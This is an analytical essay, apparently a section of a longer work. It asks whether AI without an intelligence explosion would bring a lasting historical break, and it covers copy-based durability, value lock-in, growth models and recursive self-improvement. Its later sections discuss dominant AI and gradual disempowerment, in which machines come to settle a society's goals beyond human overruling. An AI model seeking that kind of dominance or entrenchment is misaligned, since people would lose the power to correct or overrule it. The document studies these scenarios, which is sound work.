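A program can outlast its hardware because its owner can copy it. Suppose the owner keeps five copies of a machine's program and memory in five cities. Each copy has a 5 percent chance of being lost to fire, flood or a fault in any given year, and at the end of each year the owner replaces any lost copies from the survivors. The machine is permanently lost only if all five copies are lost in the same year. If the losses are independent, the probability of that is 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003 percent a year, which is once in 3.2 million years on average.

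Most of the long lifetime comes from replacing lost copies. A single copy would last twenty years on average. Five copies would last only about 45 years if nobody replaced the lost ones, because each loss would leave fewer in reserve. If lost copies were replaced every year, each additional copy would multiply the average lifetime by twenty.

The failures are unlikely to be fully independent. A war could destroy all five sites, or every site could install the same faulty update. If a shared cause destroys all the copies with probability 0.1 percent a year, the average lifetime falls from 3.2 million years to about 1,000. Adding a sixth copy would raise the average to 64 million years if failures were independent, but with the shared cause it would stay at about 1,000.

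Finnveden and colleagues similarly think that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy a well-protected system. They cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million a year, for natural disasters that would permanently end civilisation. If such disasters were the only shared cause of failure, the five copies in the example would last around 760,000 years. People therefore pose a much greater risk than natural disasters to a system with good backups.

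Digital storage can also correct small errors by keeping several copies of a number and using the value that most of them agree on. Running each step of a calculation on several machines allows the same check. Finnveden and colleagues explain that a calculation of *w* steps then needs on the order of *w* log *w* steps. Near-perfect reliability therefore requires only modest extra work. Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles the logarithm, so the work grows about two million times instead of one million.

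But the calculation covers only copies, and a stored copy does not think. In Vinge's "Wheel of Time", where civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, the most important people are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools. A superhuman program could survive such a collapse on a disk but go unused for 300 years because nobody had the electricity to run it.

### From preserved goals to lock-in

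MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that religions and political institutions can last for centuries partly because people can copy their scriptures and constitutions unchanged. Finnveden and colleagues argue in five steps that AI could make institutions last far longer.

1. Engineers build machines that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The machines do not have to be superhuman.
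2. An institution stores its values in one or more of these minds. A mind can hold more detail than a written text and can apply it to cases the founders never considered. Error correction and distant copies protect it from damage.
3. Machines that share the institution's values do all the work it needs to survive, including military and administrative work. It no longer depends on soldiers and officials who might disobey.
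4. When the institution suspects that a machine has drifted away from the original values, it starts a fresh copy of the stored original and asks for its judgment.
5. The institution has so much military and economic power that no rival can overthrow it, and it stops others from building comparable weapons or leaving to found rival civilisations in space.

They argue that an institution like this could pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, not that anyone will do it. They are fairly sure about storing the values and defending the institution, but less sure that people can build machines that faithfully share its values and keep them.

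MacAskill, who also discussed lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), imagines a dominant government that assigns an AI to enforce a constitution. Whenever a dispute arose, the government could reload the original AI, as if the Supreme Court could consult the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. In his darker example, Stalin fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

MacAskill adds that a regime would not need permanent security from the start. A world government that was very likely to keep power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each stage has a 90 percent chance of success. Ten stages, each twice as long as the last, would take 10,230 years, and the regime would have about a 35 percent chance of surviving them all. If its yearly risk stayed at about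 1 percent, as in the first decade, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. The argument therefore depends on the yearly risk halving with each stage. MacAskill's historical examples, from medieval crusades to modern dictatorships, show that rulers often try to entrench themselves, but not that their risk of losing power keeps falling in this way.

Bostrom had described a related outcome in his 1998 comment on Vinge. Under what he called the track hypothesis, the future can follow only a limited number of courses, or tracks, each corresponding to a value that influential people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence appears. Once on a track, events lead inexorably to the state of the world with as much of that value as possible. Society might change enormously along the way, whereas under MacAskill's constitution much of it could stay the same. Bostrom warned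 that someone who knew the track might still be unable to describe its end, because it could be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, for example. His hypothesis assumes that a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values.

Human-level machines are enough for lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues describe it, so their argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Superhuman cognition therefore would not explain the result. If obedient machines of ordinary ability fixed a society's values for 10,000 years, that would certainly change history, but the cause would be the machines' obedience and durability.

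### Drift, rivals, obsolescence and replacement

Hanson doubted that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of the book, he pointed out that people change their values during their lives, and that firms, clubs, cities and nations change theirs even though they are "roughly immortal". He added that software is also immortal, yet it "consistently rots". Its files stay the same, but the programs and devices around it change until it no longer works with them, and each repair can introduce new faults.

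Finnveden and colleagues accept part of this. Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data correctly, but a machine's goals may still change as it correctly processes new information. If its goals are not separate from the rest of its thinking, as seems to be the case in humans, everything it learns could shift them a little. Their remedies include resetting machines often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and letting many copies vote. A very cautious institution could also stop research in philosophy, or even halt technological progress.

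These remedies conflict with the main benefit of a long lifetime. A machine with 200 years of experience has had the most time for its goals to drift, so the institution would trust it least and give more authority to fresh copies with hardly any experience. It would be difficult for one machine to have both centuries of experience and undisturbed values. The institution might still get the benefits of both by letting experienced machines advise and fresh ones decide.

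Rivals threaten lock-in more than they threaten long life. As Hanson wrote, a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Finnveden and colleagues list states that outsiders brought down, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years, but argue that a world government would have no such outsiders. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to produce a dominant power, because even a small lead would quickly become decisive. Without an explosion, a dominant power is less likely and would probably have to emerge through conquest or agreement. He also suggests that rivals could keep each other's regimes in place if defence became much easier than attack.

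Finnveden and colleagues also consider what it would cost a dominant institution to watch everyone. In 2022, renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one machine to watch each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the slowest of those rates, the yearly cost would be about $19 trillion after twenty years. They think an institution could probably manage with much less surveillance, which seems right, since most people would have no means of threatening it.

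A machine can also become obsolete while it still works. If new machines improve by 2 percent a year, as in Thorstad's slow case, a 35-year-old machine will face competitors twice as capable. Its owner could keep upgrading it, but after enough upgrades it would be hard to say whether it was still the same system. A dominant institution could ban better machines and accept the loss. In this respect the absence of an intelligence explosion helps the claim, because machines stay useful longer when their successors improve slowly.

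People also replace things on purpose. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2012) recount in *Introduction* that Thomas Jefferson argued that the dead should not govern the living and proposed that constitutions expire after nineteen years, a figure he took from actuarial tables. An owner who decides to retire a machine can delete every copy at once. If there is a 20 percent chance of that decision each year, the machine will last five years on average, however many copies exist.

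### How long companies and constitutions last

A machine needs an owner or a government to keep it running, so the lifetimes of institutions matter too. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found that the risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age, apart from a short period of safety after a company entered the market. Earlier researchers had proposed that young companies were the most fragile, or that old ones became rigid and failed.

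If companies face a constant yearly risk λ of disappearing, the share left after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and half are gone after 0.69/λ years. When Daepp and colleagues included companies still alive at the end of their study, they estimated λ at 0.058, which gives a half-life of about twelve years. The half-life was seven years when they counted only companies that entered and left the market during the study. They summarise it as about a decade in every sector. If that half-life held indefinitely, about one company in a thousand would last 100 years and one in a million would last 200. They suspect that more companies have very long lives than this formula implies.

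Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of these deaths, and bankruptcies and liquidations together for only 8 percent. When one company buys another, the staff, buildings and software may all carry on under a new name. A superhuman machine could easily survive such a sale, though a buyer that already had a better one might switch it off.

In a comment under Hanson's review, a reader objected that firms grow arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent with age. The data give little support to this, but they do not support Hanson's claim that firms are "roughly immortal" either. Companies die at a high rate even though they do not age. The same could be true of machines, so we cannot infer how long they will run from the fact that they do not age biologically.

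National constitutions do only slightly better. According to the University of Illinois' *well constituted constitutions* (2007), some 760 of them lasted an average of sixteen years, with averages of about ten in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. The American constitution, in force since 1789, is the oldest. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than nineteen years, so Jefferson's proposed limit was close to the median lifespan. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* repeats an old joke about how often France replaces its constitution. The texts of the old French constitutions survive but no longer govern anyone, and a perfectly preserved machine could likewise lose its authority.

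Elkins and colleagues concluded that flexible, specific and inclusive constitutions tend to last longer. Flexibility helps because people can amend a constitution instead of discarding it. MacAskill himself says that the values of America's founders have survived in modified form. Both points suggest that institutions last by allowing change, which would make it harder to fix a detailed set of values for ever.

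These figures come from institutions that people run. Finnveden and colleagues argue that machines would remove several of the usual causes of collapse, including disloyal soldiers and the death of leaders. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, an immortal ruler would still need loyal supporters, and the machines' obedience would matter more than their lifespan.

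### How long AI systems last today

AI models currently stay in use for less time than most companies last. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. It offered GPT-4.5 to software developers for less than five months. Data-centre owners usually write off their processors within about six years, and some chips fail earlier. *Eigenism* (2026), a work on ethics between humans and AI systems, lists deprecation, obsolete algorithms and the loss of computing power among the threats to an AI's continued existence. These threats all depend heavily on what owners decide to pay for.

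A developer that withdraws a model can still keep its weights. *Eigenism* suggests that people might one day use saved weights and records to bring old systems back. Storage is cheap, so this may well happen, but a company's promise to keep a model's weights ends if the company closes, unless a successor takes it over. Saved weights also preserve little of what happened while the model was in use, because in most current products the weights stay fixed after training and anything the system remembers about its users is stored in separate files.

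A long operating lifetime is therefore an assumption of the claim, and the evidence so far does not support predicting one. The copying calculation shows that owners could keep a machine running that long if they were willing to pay for backups and repairs and did not want something newer. For now they replace old models because new ones are so much better. If progress slowed, which is another assumption of the claim, they would have less reason to replace a working machine.

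Some machines may also last because people depend on them and are afraid to switch them off. If a superhuman machine ran a country's electricity grid and no engineer fully understood how, its owner might keep it for decades, much as air traffic control has kept its old technology. In that case, the change would have become practically irreversible long before the machine was old.

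## Estimating economic growth without an intelligence explosion

A superhuman machine that nobody dared switch off would be an irreversible change, but it might not make anyone much richer. Whether the change would also be extreme therefore needs a separate test. Economists have modeled income more than any other measure of human progress, so it is the best place to start.

### What would match the industrial revolution

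World income per person rose more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000, after many centuries with hardly any growth. Future growth starts from a faster trend. The economist Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. If income per person keeps rising at that rate, it will be thirty times higher in about 170 years without any break in the trend. A break as large as the industrial revolution would therefore require income to reach thirty times the level that 2 percent growth would produce.

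| How long the faster growth lasts | Growth in income per person needed |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 21 percent a year |
| 50 years | 9.2 percent a year |
| 100 years | 5.5 percent a year |
| 200 years | 3.7 percent a year |

Growth of 3.7 percent a year for two centuries would produce the same total gain, but that is less than twice today's rate. By the mid-nineteenth century, British income per person was growing at least eight times as fast as before 1800. Eight times today's rate would be 16 percent a year. Growth of about 9 percent a year for fifty years falls between these two rates and seems a reasonable minimum for a shift as sharp as the industrial revolution.

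Writers on AI often discuss explosive growth, which Naudé defines as world output rising by 30 percent a year or more. An economy could grow much more slowly than that and still pass the test of extremity.

### When the feedback loop runs out

The claim assumes that no intelligence explosion takes place. To see what this rules out, suppose that AI systems do AI research, and that each doubling of their research capability lets them find improvements worth a further *r* doublings. Those improvements lead to *r*² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … doublings, including the first. If *r* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.7, the total is about 3.3 doublings, a tenfold gain, after which progress stops. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if *r* is above 1, it keeps getting faster.

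A loop that dies out can therefore still have a large effect. A tenfold gain in research capability might take machines from slightly below the best people to well above them. Developers could also keep improving the machines by adding chips and staff, and the sum doesn't include those gains.

The value of *r* depends on two opposing forces, which World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes as the drag of diminishing returns and the push of self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains one way to estimate their balance from history. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, the returns to research are strong enough for an explosion once better algorithms themselves supply the effort.

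*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to measure the loop, which it divides into three links. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so developers need less computation to train a system of a given ability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable systems, and more capable systems add to the research effort. Multiplying the strengths of the three links gives *r*.

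For the first link, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the two have doubled together. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI systems, and their figures imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop would sustain itself if those points doubled the research effort, which means each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

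They had almost no direct evidence on the third link, so they made a rough check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Even if the whole gain is real, it amounts to only about 9 percent per point, compounded. That would make *r* about 0.56, and one doubling would lead to about 2.3 doublings in all, a roughly fivefold gain.

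Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would lower *r* further, but they also think each point has been adding more to research than it used to. The result is also sensitive to their other assumptions. They list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number in their formula lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, which the reported gains would exceed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing spent running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

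*Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two staff members at the research organisation METR, describes the calibration as "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Like Thorstad's critique, the estimate gives a reason to doubt an explosion but does not show that one is impossible.

Others think an explosion is likely once machines can do AI research by themselves. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the probability that progress would keep accelerating at about 50 percent from better software alone, 65 percent from better chip designs alone, and 80 percent from producing more chips alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. The economy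 reaches a singularity within six years. If these results are right, a future without an explosion is less likely, but still worth examining.

Even an accelerating loop might not reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving an algorithm whose speed a computer can check, from the broad ones that most employers pay for. They also describe growth spurts that stall. For example, if a training run has two processes that each use half the computing, and AI eliminated the computing needed for one, the run would still need half as much as before, and any further savings would have to come from the other process. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because some researchers believe that agents have so far found only the easiest improvements.

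### A one-time gain

Suppose the self-improvement loop stops after producing many machines that think better than the best people. Hanson argued in his 1998 comment on Vinge that this would raise output once without permanently raising its growth rate, which economists call a level effect rather than a growth effect. Smarter or faster workers make some kinds of production cheaper. Output rises while firms take advantage of the lower costs, and then growth returns to its old rate.

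If superhuman machines doubled output over twenty years, they would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. An economy that had been growing at 2 percent would grow at about 5.6 percent for two decades and then return to 2 percent. People living through those decades would probably call it a revolution, and their grandchildren would still be twice as rich as they would otherwise have been. But the machines would have provided only one doubling, and a thirtyfold gain takes almost five.

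Hanson supported his argument with cases in which people had become more capable without speeding up progress. Average intelligence test scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers far more productive, yet chips improved no faster than before because the design problems became harder. These examples all concern people who gradually acquired better tools, so they are weaker evidence about machines that could replace the engineers.

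The argument also depends on whether extra research raises growth permanently or only temporarily. If ideas keep getting harder to find, an economy needs more and more researchers to maintain its growth, and a one-time increase in their number raises the growth rate only temporarily. The rising research effort in many industries seems to support this. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that the same evidence has another possible explanation. When a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement, while the number of products grows with the population. In such models, a lasting increase in research effort per product can raise growth permanently.

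A machine that keeps improving can also produce a series of small level effects, which amounts to faster growth while the improvement lasts. In Thorstad's slow case, machines improve by 2 percent a year. If all of that improvement passed into output, growth would rise from 2 to about 4 percent, and after about 170 years income would be thirty times its old trend level. The assumption is generous, but the example shows how slow improvement could eventually match the total gain of the industrial revolution, though with a less sharp change in the growth rate.

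### Machines that build machines

The economy could grow rapidly even if machines stopped getting smarter, as long as their numbers kept increasing. Human workers take about two decades to raise and train, so the workforce cannot expand quickly. If machines could replace workers completely, firms could expand the supply of labour by building more machines.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of this kind. Let *s* be the share of output that people invest, *a* the yearly output of each unit of capital, and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. If production needs no human labour, the stock of machines and the output they produce both grow at the rate

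*g* = *s*·*a* − *d*.

Suppose *s* is 0.25 and *a* is 1, so that a machine worth $1 million produces $1 million of goods a year. If machines last five years, about a fifth of them wear out each year, so *d* is 0.20 and growth is 5 percent. If they last fifty years, *d* is 0.02 and growth is 23 percent. These figures are only illustrative. The table also shows results for an *a* of 0.4, about the ratio of output to capital that *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses for today's economy.

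| Lifetime of the machines | Growth if *a* = 1 | Growth if *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 percent | −10 percent |
| 50 years | 23 percent | 8 percent |
| 500 years | 24.8 percent | 9.8 percent |

With a constant population, growth of 23 percent a year would bring income per person to thirty times its trend level in about 18 years. At 5 percent, that would take 117 years. With *a* at 0.4 and machines that last only five years, the economy would shrink, because the machines would wear out faster than it could replace them.

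The lifetime in this formula is that of the physical machine. A program that survives for centuries by moving between computers does not reduce *d*, because its owner still has to buy the computers. If the hardware lasts six years, as data-centre owners now assume for their processors, growth with *a* = 1 is about 8 percent however old the program is. Extending the hardware's life from five years to fifty adds 18 percentage points to growth, but extending it from fifty years to 500 adds less than two.

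The most important assumption is that machines can do every job in making more machines, including mining, construction, repairs and running power stations. If people had to do even one of these jobs, a shortage of workers could hold up the rest. The formula also assumes that *a* stays the same as machines multiply, and that people keep investing a quarter of what they produce and allow firms to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

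Natural resources set another limit. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other resources in fixed supply always receive 5 percent of income. Each additional machine then adds slightly less to output than the one before. Without technical progress, growth eventually stops, so even self-reproducing machines raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If technology improves, growth settles at 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, times the rate of technical progress, so progress of 1 percent a year would support 20 percent annual growth. The same formula gives a multiplier of only 1.5 when machines and other capital receive a third of income, roughly as they do today.

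Trammell and Korinek think a hard shortage of resources is unlikely in the foreseeable future, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground. But if energy use rose with output at 23 percent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight after about forty years. Forty years of such growth would pass the test of extremity many times over, but growth at that pace could not continue permanently on Earth.

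Under the formula, machines with ordinary human competence at every job would be enough, provided that they were cheap and could reproduce. Trammell and Korinek point out that the machines need not improve suddenly, because if people can build one that does all kinds of work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. Such an economy could meet the test of extremity and still fail the test of difference in kind, because superhuman cognition would not explain its growth. Superhuman machines would explain it only if people could not have worked out how to automate the remaining jobs themselves.

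Most people could also gain little from this growth. In these models, workers' share of income usually falls towards zero, while wages may rise or fall. People who owned part of the machine stock would become very rich, but those who lived on wages alone might not. Machines might also multiply rapidly while the things people want most, such as personal care, still required human labour. A thirtyfold rise in output per person would then greatly overstate the change in how people lived.

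It may be hard to have so much growth without an intelligence explosion. Higher output pays for more chips, which make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems raise output again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone cannot. An economy that grew at 23 percent a year could spend enormous sums on AI research. Intelligence would keep improving slowly only if it were limited by something that money could not easily buy, such as ideas or the results of slow experiments.

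### Tasks that machines cannot speed up

Many economists doubt that machines will do everything, and a few remaining human tasks can limit the output of a whole economy. Let *b* be the weight of the tasks that machines have taken over, and let *M* and *L* be the machine and human inputs, both starting at 1. One simple formula for output is

*Y* = 1/(*b*/*M* + (1 − *b*)/*L*).

As *M* grows without limit, *b*/*M* approaches zero and output approaches 1/(1 − *b*). Unlimited machine input only doubles output if it covers half the tasks, and multiplies it tenfold if it covers 90 percent. Similarly, a restaurant whose kitchen could cook any number of meals instantly could still serve only as many as its waiters could carry.

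Jones and Tonetti use a more general version that includes the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The formula above corresponds to a *σ* of 0.5, but they prefer 0.3, which makes the remaining tasks an even tighter limit.

| Weight of the tasks with unlimited machines | Gain in output if *σ* = 0.5 | Gain in output if *σ* = 0.3 |
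|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 7.2 times |

A thirtyfold gain would require unlimited machines on about 97 percent of tasks if *σ* is 0.5, and on 99.96 percent if it is 0.3. By this calculation, even superhuman machines that did nearly all work could produce a smaller gain than the industrial revolution did.

But the calculation leaves *L* unchanged, although people whose jobs disappeared could move into the remaining ones. Suppose people did everything at first and machines then took over 90 percent of the tasks. If all the displaced workers could do the remaining tasks equally well, each task would have ten times as many people. With a *σ* of 0.5, output would then rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Only some could retrain, so the true figure would probably lie between the two. The bottleneck argument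 is strongest where a task needs skills or licences that few displaced workers could acquire.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would happen if machines did all cognitive work, in unlimited amounts. They take this work to account for a third of output. With a *σ* of 0.3 the economy would grow by just under a fifth, and with a *σ* of 0.5 by half. With a *σ* of 0.75 it would become about 3.4 times as large. Machines that did only cognitive work would therefore raise output far less than the industrial revolution did, unless their ideas also transformed physical work. Examples of the remaining tasks include rewiring a renovated building and comforting a confused patient at night. A superhuman machine might design a robot electrician, but a patient might still want a person. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's guess that people will stay in demand for childcare, sport and religious services,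 where customers care who does the work.

Software accounts for only about 2 percent of American output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did all software work, in unlimited amounts, the economy would grow by about 2 percent with a *σ* of 0.5, and by less with a *σ* of 0.3. The gain is this small because everything else people produce would still limit output.

Jones makes the same point with hardware. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In the working-paper version of his essay, Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". He adds that weak links may bring the dangers sooner, because breaking one essential link can stop everything that depends on it. A machine that was superhuman only at software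 could raise output by a few percent and still help an attacker shut down the financial system. The change might then be extreme because of the damage, long before there were large economic gains.

### Forecasts and current data

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from barely noticeable to infinite. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, the first estimate implies about 1 percent more output and the second about 7 percent. Neither estimate concerns machines that surpass the best people at most intellectual work, so neither contradicts the claim that such machines would be a qualitative break in history.

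Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three.

Jones and Tonetti look further ahead with a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They estimate that machines have historically raised incomes mainly by spreading to more tasks. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the old ones, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

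In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They regard the two cases as extremes. The fast case already looks too high for the early years, because it puts growth in 2020 at 4.2 percent, about twice the usual American rate.

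In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor quotes the paper's fast case as 13 percent growth in 2040, which is higher than in the March 2026 draft, but expects at least 30 percent, predicting that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Jones and Tonetti label their draft preliminary, and its estimates of past automation are especially uncertain. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was only half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

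Their slow case comes closest to a growth effect without an explosion. In one version, people always do some of the work, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. The long-run growth rate is Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself across the whole economy. If Φ is 0.95 and *n* is 1 percent, long-run growth is 19 percent a year, which would easily pass the test of extremity if it lasted a few decades. But the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. The rate is also sensitive to Φ and *n*. A Φ of 0.8 would give only 4 percent, and if the population stopped growing, as many forecasters expect, there would be no long-run growth at all.

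Jones and Tonetti also ran the slow case with 3 percent of tasks that machines can never do, and again with machines eventually doing everything. Growth falls to about 0.5 percent a year in the long run if some tasks stay closed to machines, and explodes under full automation. For the first 75 years, however, incomes in all three versions are almost identical. If the slow case is right, 75 years of national accounts would not show whether the economy was heading for stagnation or a break greater than the industrial revolution. It would be more useful to track whether machines were learning to do the tasks that people still did.

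## Judging whether machines would take over decisions from people

People still decide what all the other tasks are for. Earlier technologies changed what people could do, but people chose whether to do it. If superhuman machines made those choices instead, they would differ from steam engines in a way that could explain why society ran differently afterwards. Making decisions is therefore the best candidate for a difference in kind. Independent thought is a weaker candidate, because a machine that thinks for itself may still only give advice.

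The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known case that machines would take over decisions from people. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post about his book *Nexus*, he argues that AI differs radically from earlier technologies because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. Gutenberg's press, for example, could copy the Bible but not write a new commentary on it. Harari concludes that AI is an agent and not a tool, meaning that it acts on its own choices instead of extending what its user can do. He told the IMF (2024) that an atom bomb could not decide whom to bomb, but AI can. *When AI decides* (The News, 2026) reports that he has also compared AI to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

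### What "decide" has to mean

If deciding only means selecting between alternatives, AI is not the first technology to do it. A landmine selects when to explode and, in a sense, whom to harm, without a person making either choice.

| What the machine settles | Example | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|
| When to act, under a fixed rule | A thermostat or a landmine | No |
| How to reach a goal that a person set | A chess program | No |
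| Which goals to pursue | A system that sets a country's research priorities | Yes |

Harari's argument depends on the third sense. His Hiroshima example fits it, since Fortune (2023) reported that he stressed that a human decided to drop the bomb. But choosing goals is hard to separate from choosing means, and a broader instruction leaves the machine more to decide. If a minister tells a machine to reduce crime, and the machine can choose between better street lighting and a camera in every home, it also settles a question about privacy that many voters would care about more than crime.

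The machine's choice must also take effect. If a machine recommends research priorities and a minister discards them, the machine has not made the decision. The machine does not need to be conscious or to want anything, because a choice that nobody reviews has the same consequences either way.

People can also stay in charge without directing the machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control over the things people care about without having control over AI systems. For example, a taxi passenger who cannot drive still controls where she ends up. Machines could therefore make millions of choices a day without taking over the decisions that matter.

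*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for when machines have taken over decisions from people. People must have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, with no realistic way of ever regaining it. Neither dependence on machines nor a temporary handover is enough. People in this position could still be numerous and prosperous.

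Harari's argument supports the claim of a qualitative break only if machines settle which goals a society pursues and people have no realistic way to overrule them. Harari sometimes uses a weaker test. He told Morning Calm (2025) that every artefact from stone tools to the atomic bomb was entirely subject to human control, which is true of a single bomb but not of the arms race that followed. People have lost control over technologies before, but the technologies did not take over the decisions.

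### Dominant and limited AI

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Nielsen distinguished a dominant AI, which would take control of every area where people care about being in charge, from a limited AI, which would excel in areas of its own and leave people in charge of the rest. He assumed that machines more intelligent than people would exist within a few decades, but still considered dominance highly questionable.

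One of his reasons was that very intelligent beings may neither want to run other people's lives nor be able to. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He also said that machines might not compete with people for the same resources. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, because they mostly occupy different niches. People have even harnessed the *Penicillium* fungus, though the relationship could also be described the other way around.

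The Feynman example shows that intelligence does not imply ambition. But a machine would not need ambition to take over decisions if its owners put it in charge, and companies already sell software to manage things. The comparison with bacteria offers little reassurance either, since people kill bacteria whenever they get in the way.

Only dominant AI clearly passes the test for difference in kind. If limited machines took over mathematics and drug design while parliaments, courts and families carried on as before, new drugs might double the human lifespan, which would be a broad and extreme change. But people would still decide how to use the mathematics and the drugs, so the machines could differ in kind only because of how they thought, which is much harder to establish.

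A dominant AI would have a power that no earlier machine had, to make important decisions rather than only advise, and that power would explain why people were no longer in charge. The change would be broad by definition, and it would be irreversible if nobody could overrule the machines. It is less certain to be extreme, because machines might govern much as people had, leaving people's incomes and lifespans similar. But one of Muehlhauser's six measures of well-being is the share of people living in democracies, and that share would effectively fall to zero if no elected person could decide anything important.

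Some cases fall between the two. A machine that controlled only a country's army would count as limited under Nielsen's definition, but whoever controls the army can often impose their will on everyone else. The same might be true of a machine that controlled all bank lending. So the number of areas machines run may matter less than whether people can still run the others without the machines' cooperation.

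### The gradual route

Nielsen wrote of an AI that seizes control, but machines could also come to dominate gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and its conference version, *Position*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental progress could be enough for people to lose control to AI, without the sudden jump in capabilities or coordinated betrayal that most such stories involve. They reason that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

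1. Companies replace workers with machines that do the job better or more cheaply, and later replace managers too. A company that refuses loses business to those that do not.
2. As wages shrink, governments collect more of their taxes from automated companies and less from workers. They then have less to lose by neglecting their citizens, much like governments that live on oil revenue.
3. Governments replace officials, police officers and soldiers. A human bureaucracy can do only what its members are willing to carry out, and this limit disappears.
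4. Machines produce much of the news, entertainment and advice that people rely on. People still vote, but machines increasingly shape the opinions behind the votes.
5. The changes reinforce one another. Economic power influences politics and culture, which in turn favour further automation.
6. People who want to reverse the process find that they no longer have anything the institutions need.

People could hand decisions over to machines step by step without an intelligence explosion or a hostile machine, and each handover could be sensible on its own. A hospital saves lives by letting the better diagnostician make the diagnosis, whether that is a person or a machine.

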